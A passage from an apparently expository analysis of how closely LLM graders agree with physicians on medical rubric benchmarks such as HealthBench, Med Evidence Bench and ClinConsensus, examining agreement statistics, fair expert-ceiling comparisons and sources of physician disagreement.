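Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader configurations with adjudicated labels on 997 criteria from 77 cases. For each case, two physicians from a group of eight independently labelled one response. A group of co-authors, led by the physicians among them, then settled the disagreements and reviewed criteria whose wording had changed.

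| Comparison | Average absolute error in case score | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physician B with the adjudicated labels | – | 0.898 |
| Physician A with the adjudicated labels | – | 0.858 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no thinking | 0.144 | 0.851 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.187 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.197 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.184 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium | 0.180 | 0.825 |
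| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | 0.226 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low | 0.189 | 0.820 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 0.216 | 0.820 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.261 | 0.795 |
| The two physicians with each other | 0.235 | 0.756 |

The words after a grader's name are its reasoning setting. "Physician A" and "physician B" are the two reviewing positions, and different people filled them in different cases.

All nine graders agree with the adjudicated labels more than the physicians agree with each other, but less than either physician agrees with those labels. Neither comparison is fair. The physicians' pairwise agreement of 0.756 uses a single physician as the reference, whereas the graders have the easier task of matching adjudicated labels. Hisada and colleagues attribute the graders' lead to adjudication, which settles differences in interpretation.

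The physicians' scores of 0.858 and 0.898 are too high as a ceiling because their own votes decided most of the reference. On these balanced labels, macro F1 is close to percent agreement, and the physicians disagree on about 24.4% of criteria. The adjudicators side with one physician on each of these, so the two physicians' shortfalls from a perfect score should add up to about 24.4 percentage points, and they do (14.2 + 10.2). The average of the two scores, 0.878, would have been the same if the adjudicators had chosen between the physicians at random.

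A fair ceiling would come from a third physician who labelled the same responses but did not help set the reference labels. The study had no such physician, but the independent-error model gives an estimate. Under this model, two physicians who agree on 75.6% of criteria are each right on about 86%. If the adjudicators were as accurate as these two, a third physician would score about 0.82 against the adjudicated labels. Four graders score above this estimate, four score about the same, and GPT-6.1-Sol scores below it.

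Another check doesn't require independent errors. Where the two physicians disagree, a grader matches exactly one of them, so its average agreement with the two is 50%. To equal their overall agreement of 75.6%, it must match their shared label on about 84% of the criteria where they agree (0.756 × 0.84 + 0.244 × 0.50 ≈ 0.757). The four best graders match about 85% of all the adjudicated labels, and they probably do at least as well on the criteria where the two physicians agreed as on those that needed an adjudicator. If so, they agree with individual physicians at least as often as the physicians agree with each other.

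The published scores are not enough to answer the question for the other five graders. Even for the best four, the result applies only to this reference, which came from physicians who were revising the rubrics while they graded. When Hisada and colleagues compared English-language graders with physicians' labels from the original HealthBench, the graders agreed with the physicians less than the physicians agreed with each other.

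The top graders' scores are too close to rank them. Qwen3.8-27B without thinking scored 0.852, 0.848 and 0.845 in three runs on the same responses, and that spread is larger than its lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

The graders rank differently on case scores. Eight have a smaller average error than the 0.235 between the two physicians. GPT-6.1-Sol passes the pairwise ceiling on labels but not on scores, where its average error is 0.261. Most of that error comes from strictness, since its scores are 0.219 too low on average.

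The physicians' 0.235 is also a lenient standard, because it includes two people's errors. If both make independent errors of similar size, the difference between their scores is typically √2 times one person's error. One physician would then be off by about 0.17 (0.235 ÷ √2) against a perfect reference, and by somewhat more against an imperfect one. Only Qwen3.8-27B without thinking, at 0.144, is clearly better than that.

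### Med Evidence Bench: a majority vote and a fourth physician

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, came closer to a fair comparison. Their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, includes cases where a model must interpret a patient's laboratory report. To validate their grader, which runs on the open model gpt-oss-120b, they drew 159 of these cases, three for each of 53 diseases or conditions. Three senior physicians who had not worked on the rubrics labelled one model's responses on every criterion, which gave 1,296 judgments. They did not see each other's labels or the grader's.

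The grader scored a macro F1 of 0.930 (95% confidence interval 0.915 to 0.945) against the majority vote of the three physicians. Zhao and colleagues compared each physician with the other two, with a fourth physician deciding when those two disagreed. The three physicians scored 0.913, 0.918 and 0.883, averaging 0.904 (interval 0.888 to 0.919). The grader scored higher than all three and also met the paper's acceptance rule.

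These references should be of equal quality because each is a majority of three physicians that excludes the rater being tested. The grader's reference is the majority of physicians 1, 2 and 3. Physician 1's reference is equivalent to the majority of physicians 2, 3 and 4, even where physician 4 did not label the criterion, because physician 4's vote could not change the result when physicians 2 and 3 agree. In the 87% model, a held-out expert and a grader as accurate as an expert would both score 83.6%.

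This argument requires the fourth physician to be about as accurate as the others and to judge without seeing their labels. Zhao and colleagues describe blinding for the three reviewers but not for the fourth physician, who may have seen the others' labels.

If it did not, the physicians' scores are probably too high, because a fourth physician who saw all three labels might side with the majority. In the extreme case, each physician's reference would become the majority vote that includes their own label, and the expected score in the 87% model would rise from 83.6% to 88.7%. The grader's real lead would be larger than the published one. A careless fourth physician would lower the physicians' scores instead. If the fourth physician guessed, the reference would be no more accurate than a single expert, and the expected score would fall to 77.4%.

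Zhao and colleagues also report results for six stages of reasoning:

| Stage | Judgments | Grader (95% interval) | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying clinical information | 174 | 0.912 (0.845–0.966) | 0.873 |
| Clinical calculation | 120 | 0.968 (0.931–1.000) | 0.962 |
| Matching evidence | 318 | 0.902 (0.849–0.947) | 0.871 |
| Applying evidence | 153 | 0.848 (0.789–0.902) | 0.801 |
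| Clinical recommendation | 234 | 0.873 (0.811–0.925) | 0.809 |
| Critical-error detection | 297 | 0.906 (0.825–0.970) | 0.930 |
| All stages | 1,296 | 0.930 (0.915–0.945) | 0.904 |

The grader and the physicians both score lowest on applying evidence to the patient and next lowest on clinical recommendations, which suggests that the same criteria are hard for both. Zhao and colleagues warn against interpreting the grader's higher scores on the two evidence stages as an advantage over physicians. The criteria for applying evidence were ambiguous enough that one physician scored only 0.717, and few responses met the criteria for matching evidence.

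Critical-error detection is the only stage where the grader scores below the physicians. It covers dangerous mistakes, such as altering a laboratory value or misusing a threshold, and "met" means the response contains the mistake. The gap of 0.024 is small compared with the interval and comes from very few labels. The grader disagreed with the majority on 6 of the 297 judgments, and the physicians disagreed with their references on 6, 2 and 5.

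The published F1 scores and kappa also fit a two-way table in which the majority found 17 critical errors and the grader caught 14 of them, missed three and raised three false alarms. The grader's sensitivity to critical errors is therefore 14 ÷ 17 = 82%, but with so few cases the true value could be much higher or lower. The overall macro F1 of 0.930 gives almost no information about the risk of missing a critical error.

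The validation covers one model's responses to the laboratory cases. Zhao and colleagues did not test the grader on the benchmark's 852 standardized scenarios, which make up a larger share of the points.

### How to compare like with like

In a fair comparison, the grader and an expert are scored against the same labels, or against labels made in the same way from the judgments of equally good experts. Neither the grader nor the expert being scored can have influenced the labels. Both must also be scored on the same responses and criteria, using the same statistic.

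With two experts, the developer can measure the grader's agreement with each expert, average the two results, and compare that average with the agreement between the experts. With three experts, the same method uses all three expert pairs. The developer can also hold out one expert and use only the labels on which the other two agree, but this drops the contested criteria and makes both the grader and the held-out expert look better. A blinded fourth expert can settle the contested criteria so that they don't have to be dropped.

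With four experts, the developer can hold out each in turn and use the majority vote of the other three as the reference. The developer scores both the grader and the held-out expert against that reference, subtracts the expert's score from the grader's, and averages the difference over the four rounds. A positive average shows only that the grader agrees with the panel more than an expert does. If the experts share a mistaken belief, a grader that corrects it will lose points.

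## Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench's developers published the physician labels they used to validate their grader, GPT-4.1. Two physicians judging the same response on the same criterion disagree more than a fifth of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas studied the causes and concluded that the resulting ceiling on agreement is largely structural, so better rubrics alone would not raise it. But their results suggest that clearer questions could prevent a substantial part of the disagreement, and the data cannot show whether the rest is permanent.

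### The validation data

The data set contains 60,896 labels from 186 physicians. The labels cover 29,511 items, each pairing one response with one criterion (the paper calls them "cases"). Physicians chose the label "met" 77.0% of the time. Each item has labels from two to five physicians, and 94.1% of items have exactly two. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of items.

Every item uses one of 34 "consensus" criteria, which HealthBench applies to many different conversations. The data set doesn't include the criteria that physicians wrote for individual HealthBench conversations, so a ceiling calculated from these labels may not apply to the rest of the benchmark.

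Borgohain and Mariathas cite the original HealthBench paper, in which GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 with the physicians, and the physicians had a macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.73 with each other, depending on the conversation's theme. They also repeat a statement that agreement ranges from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

That range only fits macro F1, not percent agreement. Physicians agreed on 77.5% of all items, which is above the top of the range. Across seven groups of criteria, they split on 19.2% of items for hedging (how a response expresses uncertainty) to 30.0% for context seeking (whether it asks for missing information), so percent agreement was between 70% and 81% in every group. Agreement of 55% would also be worse than chance, because two physicians who each labeled a random 77% of items "met" would agree on 65% of them.

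### The same agreement in other statistics

The published rates are enough to estimate the other statistics if we assume that two physicians label every item and have the same base rate. For 400 typical items, the two-way table is then (263, 45, 45, 47). The values below are calculated from this table and do not appear in the paper. The last column is for a grader that always answers "met".

| | Two physicians | Always-"met" grader and one physician |
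|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| PABAK | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| AC1 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

As in the earlier invented example, only kappa and macro F1 clearly separate the physicians from a grader that reads nothing.

The physicians agree much less on "not met" labels than on "met" labels. In the table, each physician gives 92 "not met" labels, and the other gives the same label in 47 of those cases, or 51%. For "met" labels, agreement is 85%.

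GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 is slightly above the estimated 0.68 for a pair of physicians. If the items were pooled in the same way for both figures, GPT-4.1 agreed with individual physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

### Where the variation in labels comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas first asked why some labels are "met" and others "not met". They fitted a linear mixed model, which treats each label (1 for "met", 0 for "not met") as the sum of four parts: an overall average, an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion, and a residual for everything else. The model then estimates how much each part varies:

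| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician variance of 0.0043 reflects differences in how lenient physicians are overall. Its square root is 0.066, so a physician's share of "met" labels is typically about 7 percentage points above or below the average. These differences have little effect on agreement. They add twice their variance to the rate at which two physicians disagree, which accounts for less than 1 percentage point of the 22.5% disagreement rate. In a separate test, Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, and disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

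The criterion's share reflects how easy each criterion is to meet. By the earlier formula for pooled labels, physicians who knew each criterion's base rate but never read a response would have a kappa of about 0.16. Kappa between two physicians on a single criterion is therefore roughly 0.25, lower than the pooled 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual using *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about inconsistent professional judgment. The book distinguishes three kinds of noise. Level noise is a difference in overall leniency between people. Pattern noise is a person's individual reaction to particular cases, such as a physician's unusual strictness about drug interactions. Occasion noise is variation in how one person judges the same case at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas equate the physician's 2.4% with level noise and the 81.8%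 residual with pattern and occasion noise combined.

This overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the response. Some responses tell a user to call an ambulance and others don't. Even if two physicians agree perfectly about which ones do, the variation between responses still ends up in the residual.

The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance among physicians judging the same item is half the probability that two of them differ, or 0.225 ÷ 2 = 0.1125. Subtracting the 0.0043 for leniency leaves 0.108, so disagreement is still the largest source of variation, but it accounts for about 60% of the total variance instead of 82%. The rest of the residual, about 0.040 or 22% of the total, comes from differences between responses that both physicians recognize.

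### What predicts a split

Borgohain and Mariathas then analyzed which items the physicians split on. The criterion explained 3.9% of the variance in disagreement when they recorded only whether the physicians split, and 3.6% with two measures that also account for how evenly the physicians split. A logistic version of the model gave 6.9%. Knowing the criterion therefore helps more in predicting whether a response will pass than in predicting whether physicians will disagree about it.

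These percentages make the criterion seem less important than it is. A split is a yes-or-no event, so most of its variance would be unexplained even if we knew the exact chance of a split on every item. If the criterion explains 3.9% of the variance, disagreement rates typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, for example 14% on one criterion and 31% on another.

Most of the other factors that they tested had weak effects or none:

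- Physicians disagreed about as much when judging their own specialty as when judging another. The test was weak, because the data do not record specialties and the researchers had to infer them from the kinds of conversation each physician graded.
- Disagreement varied slightly among 26 medical specialties, but no two specialties differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.
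- Criteria that called for more value judgments led to more splits, but this explained about 1% of the variation.
- A model using features such as the length of the response and the criterion ranked a split item above an agreed item 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

Physicians disagreed more about borderline responses than about clearly good or bad ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the researchers measured a response's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, and a share near one half requires disagreement. A weaker relationship remained when they excluded the item itself from the quality measure.

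The clearest result concerns missing information. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. The tags covered 8,526 items:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Share with a split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
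| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a split are the share of items with a split divided by the share without one. They are 0.280 ÷ 0.720 = 0.39 for conversations with missing context or ambiguous wording and 0.15 for those with no uncertainty, which gives the odds ratio of about 2.55. A second set of tags gave a similar result. Physicians split on 35.3% of items when the conversation lacked sufficient context and on 25.8% when it had enough.

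Genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference to how much the physicians disagreed. They were judging whether a response met a criterion, not which treatment was right. They can agree that a response describes the evidence as unsettled even if they would choose different treatments.

### Is the ceiling structural?

Most of the disagreement would probably remain if the information gaps were closed, as Borgohain and Mariathas infer from the uncertainty tags explaining only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. But 3.4% is a misleading guide to how much would disappear. If the items with missing context or ambiguous wording had split at the same rate as those without uncertainty, there would have been about 500 fewer splits out of roughly 1,640, a reduction of 31%.

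The real reduction could be smaller. Different themes in HealthBench use different criteria, and conversations with missing information may more often have criteria that are hard to judge. Context seeking, for instance, had the highest disagreement of the seven themes. A direct test would add the missing details to the conversations and have physicians grade new responses on the same criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas propose the smaller step of having physicians flag the specific items where context is missing or wording is ambiguous.

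The larger gap in the evidence is that no physician graded the same item twice, so two very different explanations fit the data equally well. One is that every physician has firm views and would give the same label again. More labels would then measure the disagreement more precisely but not remove it. The other is that every item has a correct label and physicians make independent, momentary mistakes. In that case, 22.5% disagreement implies that each physician is right about 87% of the time, as in the model used earlier. A physician who regraded an item would then match their own earlier label only 77.5% of the time, and a majority vote of five would be right on about 98% of items.

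Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this limitation and call for physicians to grade items twice. They suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this estimate on a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. On biopsies with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. This rate may be a poor guide to HealthBench, because atypia is unusually hard to diagnose. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists' diagnoses were correct by the study's standard for 75.3% of biopsies overall but only 48% of those with atypia.

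Physician disagreement caps a grader's F1, but well above GPT-4.1's 0.709, which the paper interprets as a limit of the labels rather than of the model. A grader that gave the shared label whenever two physicians agree would agree with a physician on 0.775 + 0.225 ÷ 2, or about 89%, of items. Its macro F1 would be between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on which label it gives when they split. A real grader is unlikely to reach this level, but the physicians' disagreement alone does not explain a score of 0.709. The rest of the shortfall comes from items where the physicians agree with each other and the grader disagrees with both.

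### Newer graders on the same labels

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer graders mostly on items where two physicians had agreed. After removing every item on which the physicians tied, they took 406 items from 200 HealthBench responses and used the physicians' majority label as the reference. Of these items, 356 had exactly two labels, which always agreed because ties had been removed, and the other 50 had three or more.

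Three of the graders were fast, low-priced language models. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The table shows each decision model in the version that the paper mainly compares with the language models:

| Grader | Percent agreement | Kappa | "Met" items marked "not met" | "Not met" items marked "met" |
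|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 0.59 | 18.8% | 22.3% |
| Jev | 77.1% | 0.54 | 15.6% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4% | 0.53 | 23.4% | 23.9% |
| Decider | 75.4% | 0.50 | 12.4% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 0.42 | 40.4% | 17.0% |

The graders disagreed with the physicians on 20% to 30% of items, although the physicians had almost always agreed with one another, so disagreement between physicians cannot explain most of these errors.

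The table's figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.709 because the sample, which has a base rate of 53.7%, leaves out ties and contains far more failing responses than the full data set. A rough conversion applies each grader's two error rates to the full data set's mix of items and assumes that each grader marks half of the split items "met". This gives an estimated macro F1 with an individual physician of 0.56 for Luna, 0.64 for DeepSeek and 0.67 for Gemini. The Decider reaches about 0.71 when given only the criterion and no further instructions. These inexpensive 2026 graders therefore do not clearly improve on GPT-4.1 or on the physicians' own 0.68.

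Removing ties also distorts the comparison with physicians. On all 406 items, physicians matched the majority of their colleagues 98.1% of the time, which Rao and Callison-Burch call an artifact of the selection. On the 50 items with three or more labels, the rate was 87.3%, with a kappa of 0.75. On the same comparison, Jev and the language models ranged from 73.0% to 84.1%, and the Decider ranged from 89.7% to 91.3%, depending on the instructions. With so few items, none of the graders was detectably better or worse than the physicians.

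Hisada and colleagues used the original physician labels, including those for items on which physicians disagreed. While validating graders for their Japanese benchmark, they found that 52 of its cases overlapped with HealthBench's public validation data, which supplied 412 items and 852 physician labels. Graders working in English had a macro F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, compared with 0.728 between physicians. Both figures measure agreement with individual physicians, so this comparison is fair, unlike the study's main one.

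The gap of about 0.055 is not conclusive. At HealthBench's overall base rate, a macro F1 from 412 independent items would have a standard error of about 0.03, and items from the same conversation are not independent. The cases also cover only consultations with patients and other members of the public. Still, the result does not support the idea that newer graders have passed the physicians' ceiling on HealthBench's own labels.

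Graders also tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on the items where the Decider was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong label 44.4% of the time, compared with the 24.8% expected if their errors were independent. The models may share a weakness, or the physicians may be wrong on some of these items. Labels from more physicians would help distinguish between these explanations.

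Some of the errors depend on how the developer phrases the request. One context-seeking criterion is 466 words long, and Jev matched the physicians on only 39.1% of its 23 items when given the criterion alone. With a fixed instruction that defined "met" and "not met", it matched them on 82.6%. But the same instruction made Jev less accurate on nine other criteria. The largest loss, 30.8 percentage points, was on a criterion that a response meets by containing no harmful inaccuracies. The instruction defined "met" as something being present in the response, which may have caused the loss because this criterion requires an absence. Both results come from very few items.

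### Grading the same response twice

Nobody has measured how often HealthBench's physicians would repeat their own labels, but a model grader is easy to rerun. Hisada and colleagues had their main grader, Qwen3.8-27B, judge the same responses twice on 183 criteria whose wording had not changed. It gave a different label 7.3% of the time (95% interval 5.9% to 8.8%), which they used as a noise floor. When criteria were rewritten for Japan, 17.7% of the labels changed, and only the part above 7.3% could be due to the new wording.

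*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) repeated the grading of HealthBench answers with GPT-4.1 on another day, with cleared caches and a different account key. Some comparisons between pairs of answers changed from a win to a tie or a loss, even though the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, was set to 0. But the overall results were stable, and the ranking of error types was similar in both runs, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

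Qwen agreed with itself on about 93% of labels, while two physicians agree with each other on 77.5%. The first figure measures one grader's consistency, which can be high even if the grader keeps making the same mistakes. The second also reflects differences of opinion between people, so the two figures should not be compared as measures of quality.

### Defects in the criteria

Agreement on labels is of limited value if the criteria themselves are faulty. While adapting 79 HealthBench cases for Japan, the physicians working with Hisada and colleagues flagged 67 problems in a little over 1,000 criteria. About a third of these problems came from the original benchmark. Besides the penalty for good first-aid advice described earlier, they included:

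- **Contradictions.** In a case about postpartum depression, a response could earn 7 points for suggesting that the user split or skip a dose of her antidepressant. It could lose 10 points for the same suggestion if it did not tell her to consult her psychiatrist first. The researchers attribute such conflicts to the merging of several physicians' rubrics.
- **Unfinished text.** One criterion deducts 7 points from a response that "Uses heavily technical terms like", and the sentence ends there.
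- **Duplicates.** In a case about leg cramps, a response earned 9 points for advising the user to seek care if the cramps persisted. A second criterion deducted 9 points for failing to give that advice, so one omission counted twice.
- **Criteria too broad to judge.** Eight of the 79 cases contain a criterion that the response has no factually incorrect information. A physician would have to check every statement in the response to label it. One reviewer considered it impossible to judge and proposed deleting it.

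These defects probably explain little of the 22.5% disagreement, because most are in criteria written for a single conversation, while the validation data cover only the 34 consensus criteria. They matter more for HealthBench scores.

A well-written rubric can also omit something important, because its writers have to anticipate what a response might get wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* reports that rubric grading misses some hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. If a response invents a drug interaction that no criterion mentions, the response loses no points for the error, even if a physician and a grader agree on every label.

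## Expert baselines in other medical rubric evaluations

Two physicians give the same label on 77.5% of HealthBench items. Experts agree about as often on several of the medical rubrics that other teams have tested. The graders' results vary more. One falls far short of the physicians, several roughly match them, and one trained on physicians' labels exceeds them.

### Graders compared with individual experts

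*PanCanBench* has a simple and fair design. The two oncology fellows, doctors training in the specialty, labelled one response from one of five models for each of the 40 questions. The paper compares the average agreement between its grader, GPT-5, and each fellow with the agreement between the fellows.

Between the fellows, Cohen's kappa was 0.518 and F1 was 0.855. Between GPT-5 and a fellow, kappa was 0.528 and F1 was 0.838. This F1 cannot be macro F1, which is at most (1 + 0.518) ÷ 2 = 0.759 when kappa is 0.518. If it is the F1 for "met" alone, the fellows labelled about 70% of criteria "met" and GPT-5 about 62%, and percent agreement was about 80% between the fellows and 79% between GPT-5 and a fellow. F1 for "met" favours raters who use that label often, which would explain why GPT-5 is slightly behind on F1 but not on kappa. With 424 judgments, kappa has a standard error of about 0.05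 even if the judgments are independent, so the study cannot show which pair agrees more.

Yan and colleagues used the same design for LiveMedBench and found a clear gap between the physicians and the grader, GPT-4.1. On 292 criteria, the two physicians had a macro F1 of 0.89 with each other, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.76 with each physician. If the labels were close to balance and all errors were independent, each physician would be right on about 94% of criteria and GPT-4.1 on about 79%, so the grader would make three to four times as many errors as a physician. For the reasons given earlier, the physicians' 0.89 is not a theoretical upper bound, although Yan and colleagues describe it as one.

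On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 scores slightly higher than the physicians, with a macro F1 of 0.709 compared with their estimated 0.68. GPT-4.1's score differs by 0.05 between the two rubric sets, while the physicians' differs by 0.21. Whether GPT-4.1 reaches the expert ceiling therefore depends mostly on how well the physicians agree.

The largest comparison is in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba benchmark of 2,500 Chinese-language cases with 30 unweighted criteria each. Two separate cohorts of physicians labelled responses from 11 models to the same 250 cases, which gave 82,500 labels per cohort. The first cohort had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents (doctors still in training). The second had 45, all attending physicians or more senior. Macro F1 between the cohorts averaged 0.772 across the 11 models.

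| Grader | Macro F1 with first cohort | Macro F1 with second cohort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' labels | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The comparison is fair because the graders and the physicians are both compared with one cohort's labels at a time. GPT-5.1 comes close to the physicians' 0.772, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, matches it without special training.

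But GPT-5.1 graded more strictly than the physicians. It labelled 36.9% of criteria "met", while the two cohorts labelled 51.0% and 54.3% "met". Its macro F1 scores imply that it disagreed with the cohorts on about 22% and 26% of labels, and it was stricter in about five of every six disagreements. When the cohorts disagreed with each other, each was stricter about half the time, because their "met" rates differ by only 3 percentage points. Since every criterion has the same weight, GPT-5.1's case scores would be 14 to 17 points lower on average than scores from the physicians' labels.

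Zheng and colleagues still use GPT-5.1 as their main grader because it has not learned from their own physicians' labels and because they think its strictness keeps scores conservative.

### Training a grader on physicians' labels

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 52,209 physician labels for responses from 12 models, then tested it on responses from the other 11. The trained model agrees with each cohort more than the cohorts agree with each other.

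The grader was tested on new responses, but apparently with cases and criteria it had already seen in training. Each cohort had labelled responses from 23 models to the same 250 cases, and 12 of those models supplied the training data. The 250 cases have 7,500 criteria, so the grader would have seen each test criterion about seven times during training. It could have learned how often physicians mark a given criterion "met" and how they interpret its wording.

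That knowledge is useful for grading new models on the same 250 cases, but it may not help on the benchmark's other 2,250, where many criteria occur in only one case. Training the grader on some cases and measuring agreement on others would test this.

### Agreement varies with the response

Agreement between the cohorts depended on which model had written the responses. Macro F1 was 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2, 0.812 for GPT-5.2 and 0.803 for Grok 4.1 Fast, but only 0.715 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. When Zheng and colleagues calculated macro F1 within each case, it fell below 0.6 in 5.3% to 6.5% of cases for DeepSeek, GPT and Grok, compared with 28.4% for Kimi and 28.6% for Claude.

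Some of these low values are expected because each case has only 30 labels. But if disagreements were spread evenly over the cases and about half of each case's labels were "met", only about 7% of Kimi's cases would fall below 0.6. Disagreements therefore seem to be concentrated in particular responses.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to responses that are broadly sensible but leave important details implicit. In one case, a patient with diabetes had worsening dizziness, chest tightness and high blood pressure. Claude's response identified the warning signs, but many of the disputed criteria required specific instructions, such as when to call for emergency help or a warning not to change medication without advice. Physicians differed on whether general advice was enough. Macro F1 was 0.253 for Claude's response and 0.921 for Grok's response to the same case. The score of 0.253 is well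 below the 0.50 expected from guessing, and the cohorts may have disagreed on as many as 22 of the 30 criteria. A single difference in how strictly physicians read criteria can therefore produce many disagreements.

Response style may not fully explain the gap in agreement between models, because different physicians graded different models. In the second cohort, between 21 and 31 physicians labelled the responses of each of the four models with the highest agreement, compared with between 4 and 12 for each of the other seven. Those four also generally had more people checking the labels. If the work was done in separate batches with different instructions or checks, those differences could account for part of the gap.

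Having the same physicians grade several models' responses to each case would separate the two explanations. Until then, it is unclear whether Claude's and Kimi's responses are harder to grade. The variation still matters for a developer who measures a ceiling on one model's responses and applies it to another's. A macro F1 of 0.75 would be above the physicians' agreement on Kimi's responses but well below their agreement on DeepSeek's.

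### Changing the criteria

Criteria can also be rewritten to make agreement easier. *PanCanBench* looked for unclear criteria by having two models grade the same responses. If the models' scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a third model revised the rubric.

One original criterion stated that high-dose vitamin C has not been proven to improve outcomes in pancreatic or any other cancer. The first model gave a response no points because the response did not say this, while the second gave the same response all 10 points because it did not support the treatment. The revised criterion requires the response to say explicitly that the benefit is unproven.

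The developers wanted criteria simple enough for a student preparing for medical school to apply, but the fellows' kappa was only 0.518 after these revisions. Two models can agree on a criterion whose wording still leaves room for clinical judgment, and the check cannot detect criteria that both models misread in the same way.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, report a much larger effect from a new rubric design. Their system, RubricsTree, has more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for AI health assistants that use personal data, such as readings from wearable devices. For each question, a model selects the criteria that apply. The team compared RubricsTree with an older framework that judges responses on broader principles. Gemini 3 Flash served as the grader, and a panel of one physician and five other health experts served as the reference.

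| Type of question | Kappa, older framework | Kappa, RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Advice or action plan | 0.364 | 0.806 |
| Symptoms | 0.540 | 0.724 |
| Medical explanation | 0.304 | 0.657 |
| Overall | 0.431 | 0.787 |

The increase does not show that the grader came closer to an expert ceiling. Narrower criteria are probably easier for people as well as models, so agreement among the experts may have risen too. This happened when Nakamura and colleagues clarified the definitions for one of their political science tasks. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well the six experts agreed with each other, how many judgments the kappas are based on, or how they combined the experts' labels. The base rates, which affect kappa, may also differ between the two frameworks.

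The panel's independence is also unclear. The main text describes it as separate from the panel that developed the criteria, but the appendix calls the two panels "mostly disjoint" and describes each panel's physician in nearly the same words. An expert who helped write a criterion knows what it was meant to cover and may agree with a grader more often than an outside physician would.

Another of the team's experiments, in which experts judged which criteria applied to a question, shows how much the way experts work can affect agreement. The model matched 80.6% of the experts' decisions when they selected the criteria from scratch, but 92.7% when they reviewed and corrected the model's selection. For medical explanations, agreement rose from 72% to 94%.

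Zhang and colleagues take the higher figures as evidence that the model can scale up manual review without losing rigour. The experts may instead have accepted some choices they would not have made themselves, as adjudicators may do when they see a grader's labels.

### Whole scores are a different measurement

Zhang and colleagues also report that agreement on a response's overall score rose from 0.291 to 0.876. They measured this with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses rather than from the raters. An ICC for overall scores is not comparable with a kappa or macro F1 for single criteria, even though all three have a maximum of 1.

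Some errors cancel out in a case score, and the ICC also rises when the responses differ more in quality, because the same rating errors are then small relative to the real differences. Suppose two raters each label a share *r* of criteria correctly, with independent errors, and the case score is the share of *n* criteria labelled "met". If *V* is the variance of the true scores,

ICC = (2*r* − 1)² *V* ÷ [(2*r* − 1)² *V* + *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*]

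With *r* = 0.87 and half of all labels "met", pooled kappa is always 0.55, but the ICC can take very different values:

| Criteria per case | Standard deviation of true scores | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Zhang and colleagues use ICC3, a version of the intraclass correlation that, in its usual form, ignores a constant difference in strictness between raters, as correlation does. Ratings of a whole response on a scale, without separate criteria, are even less like criterion-level labels, because raters can weigh the same strengths and faults differently.

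Correlations between case scores have similar limits. In LiveMedBench, the criterion-level grader's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' average score, compared with 0.26 when the same model rated each response as a whole, which suggests that the criteria help. But Yan and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two physicians' case scores, so there is no expert ceiling to compare with the 0.54. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.54 correlation would also be wide, from about 0.31 to 0.71.

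### What explains the differences between studies

The table below shows each study's criterion-level results in its own statistic. The HealthBench figure for physicians is the estimate derived earlier.

| Study | Experts | Judgments | Statistic | Experts | Grader | Reference for the grader |
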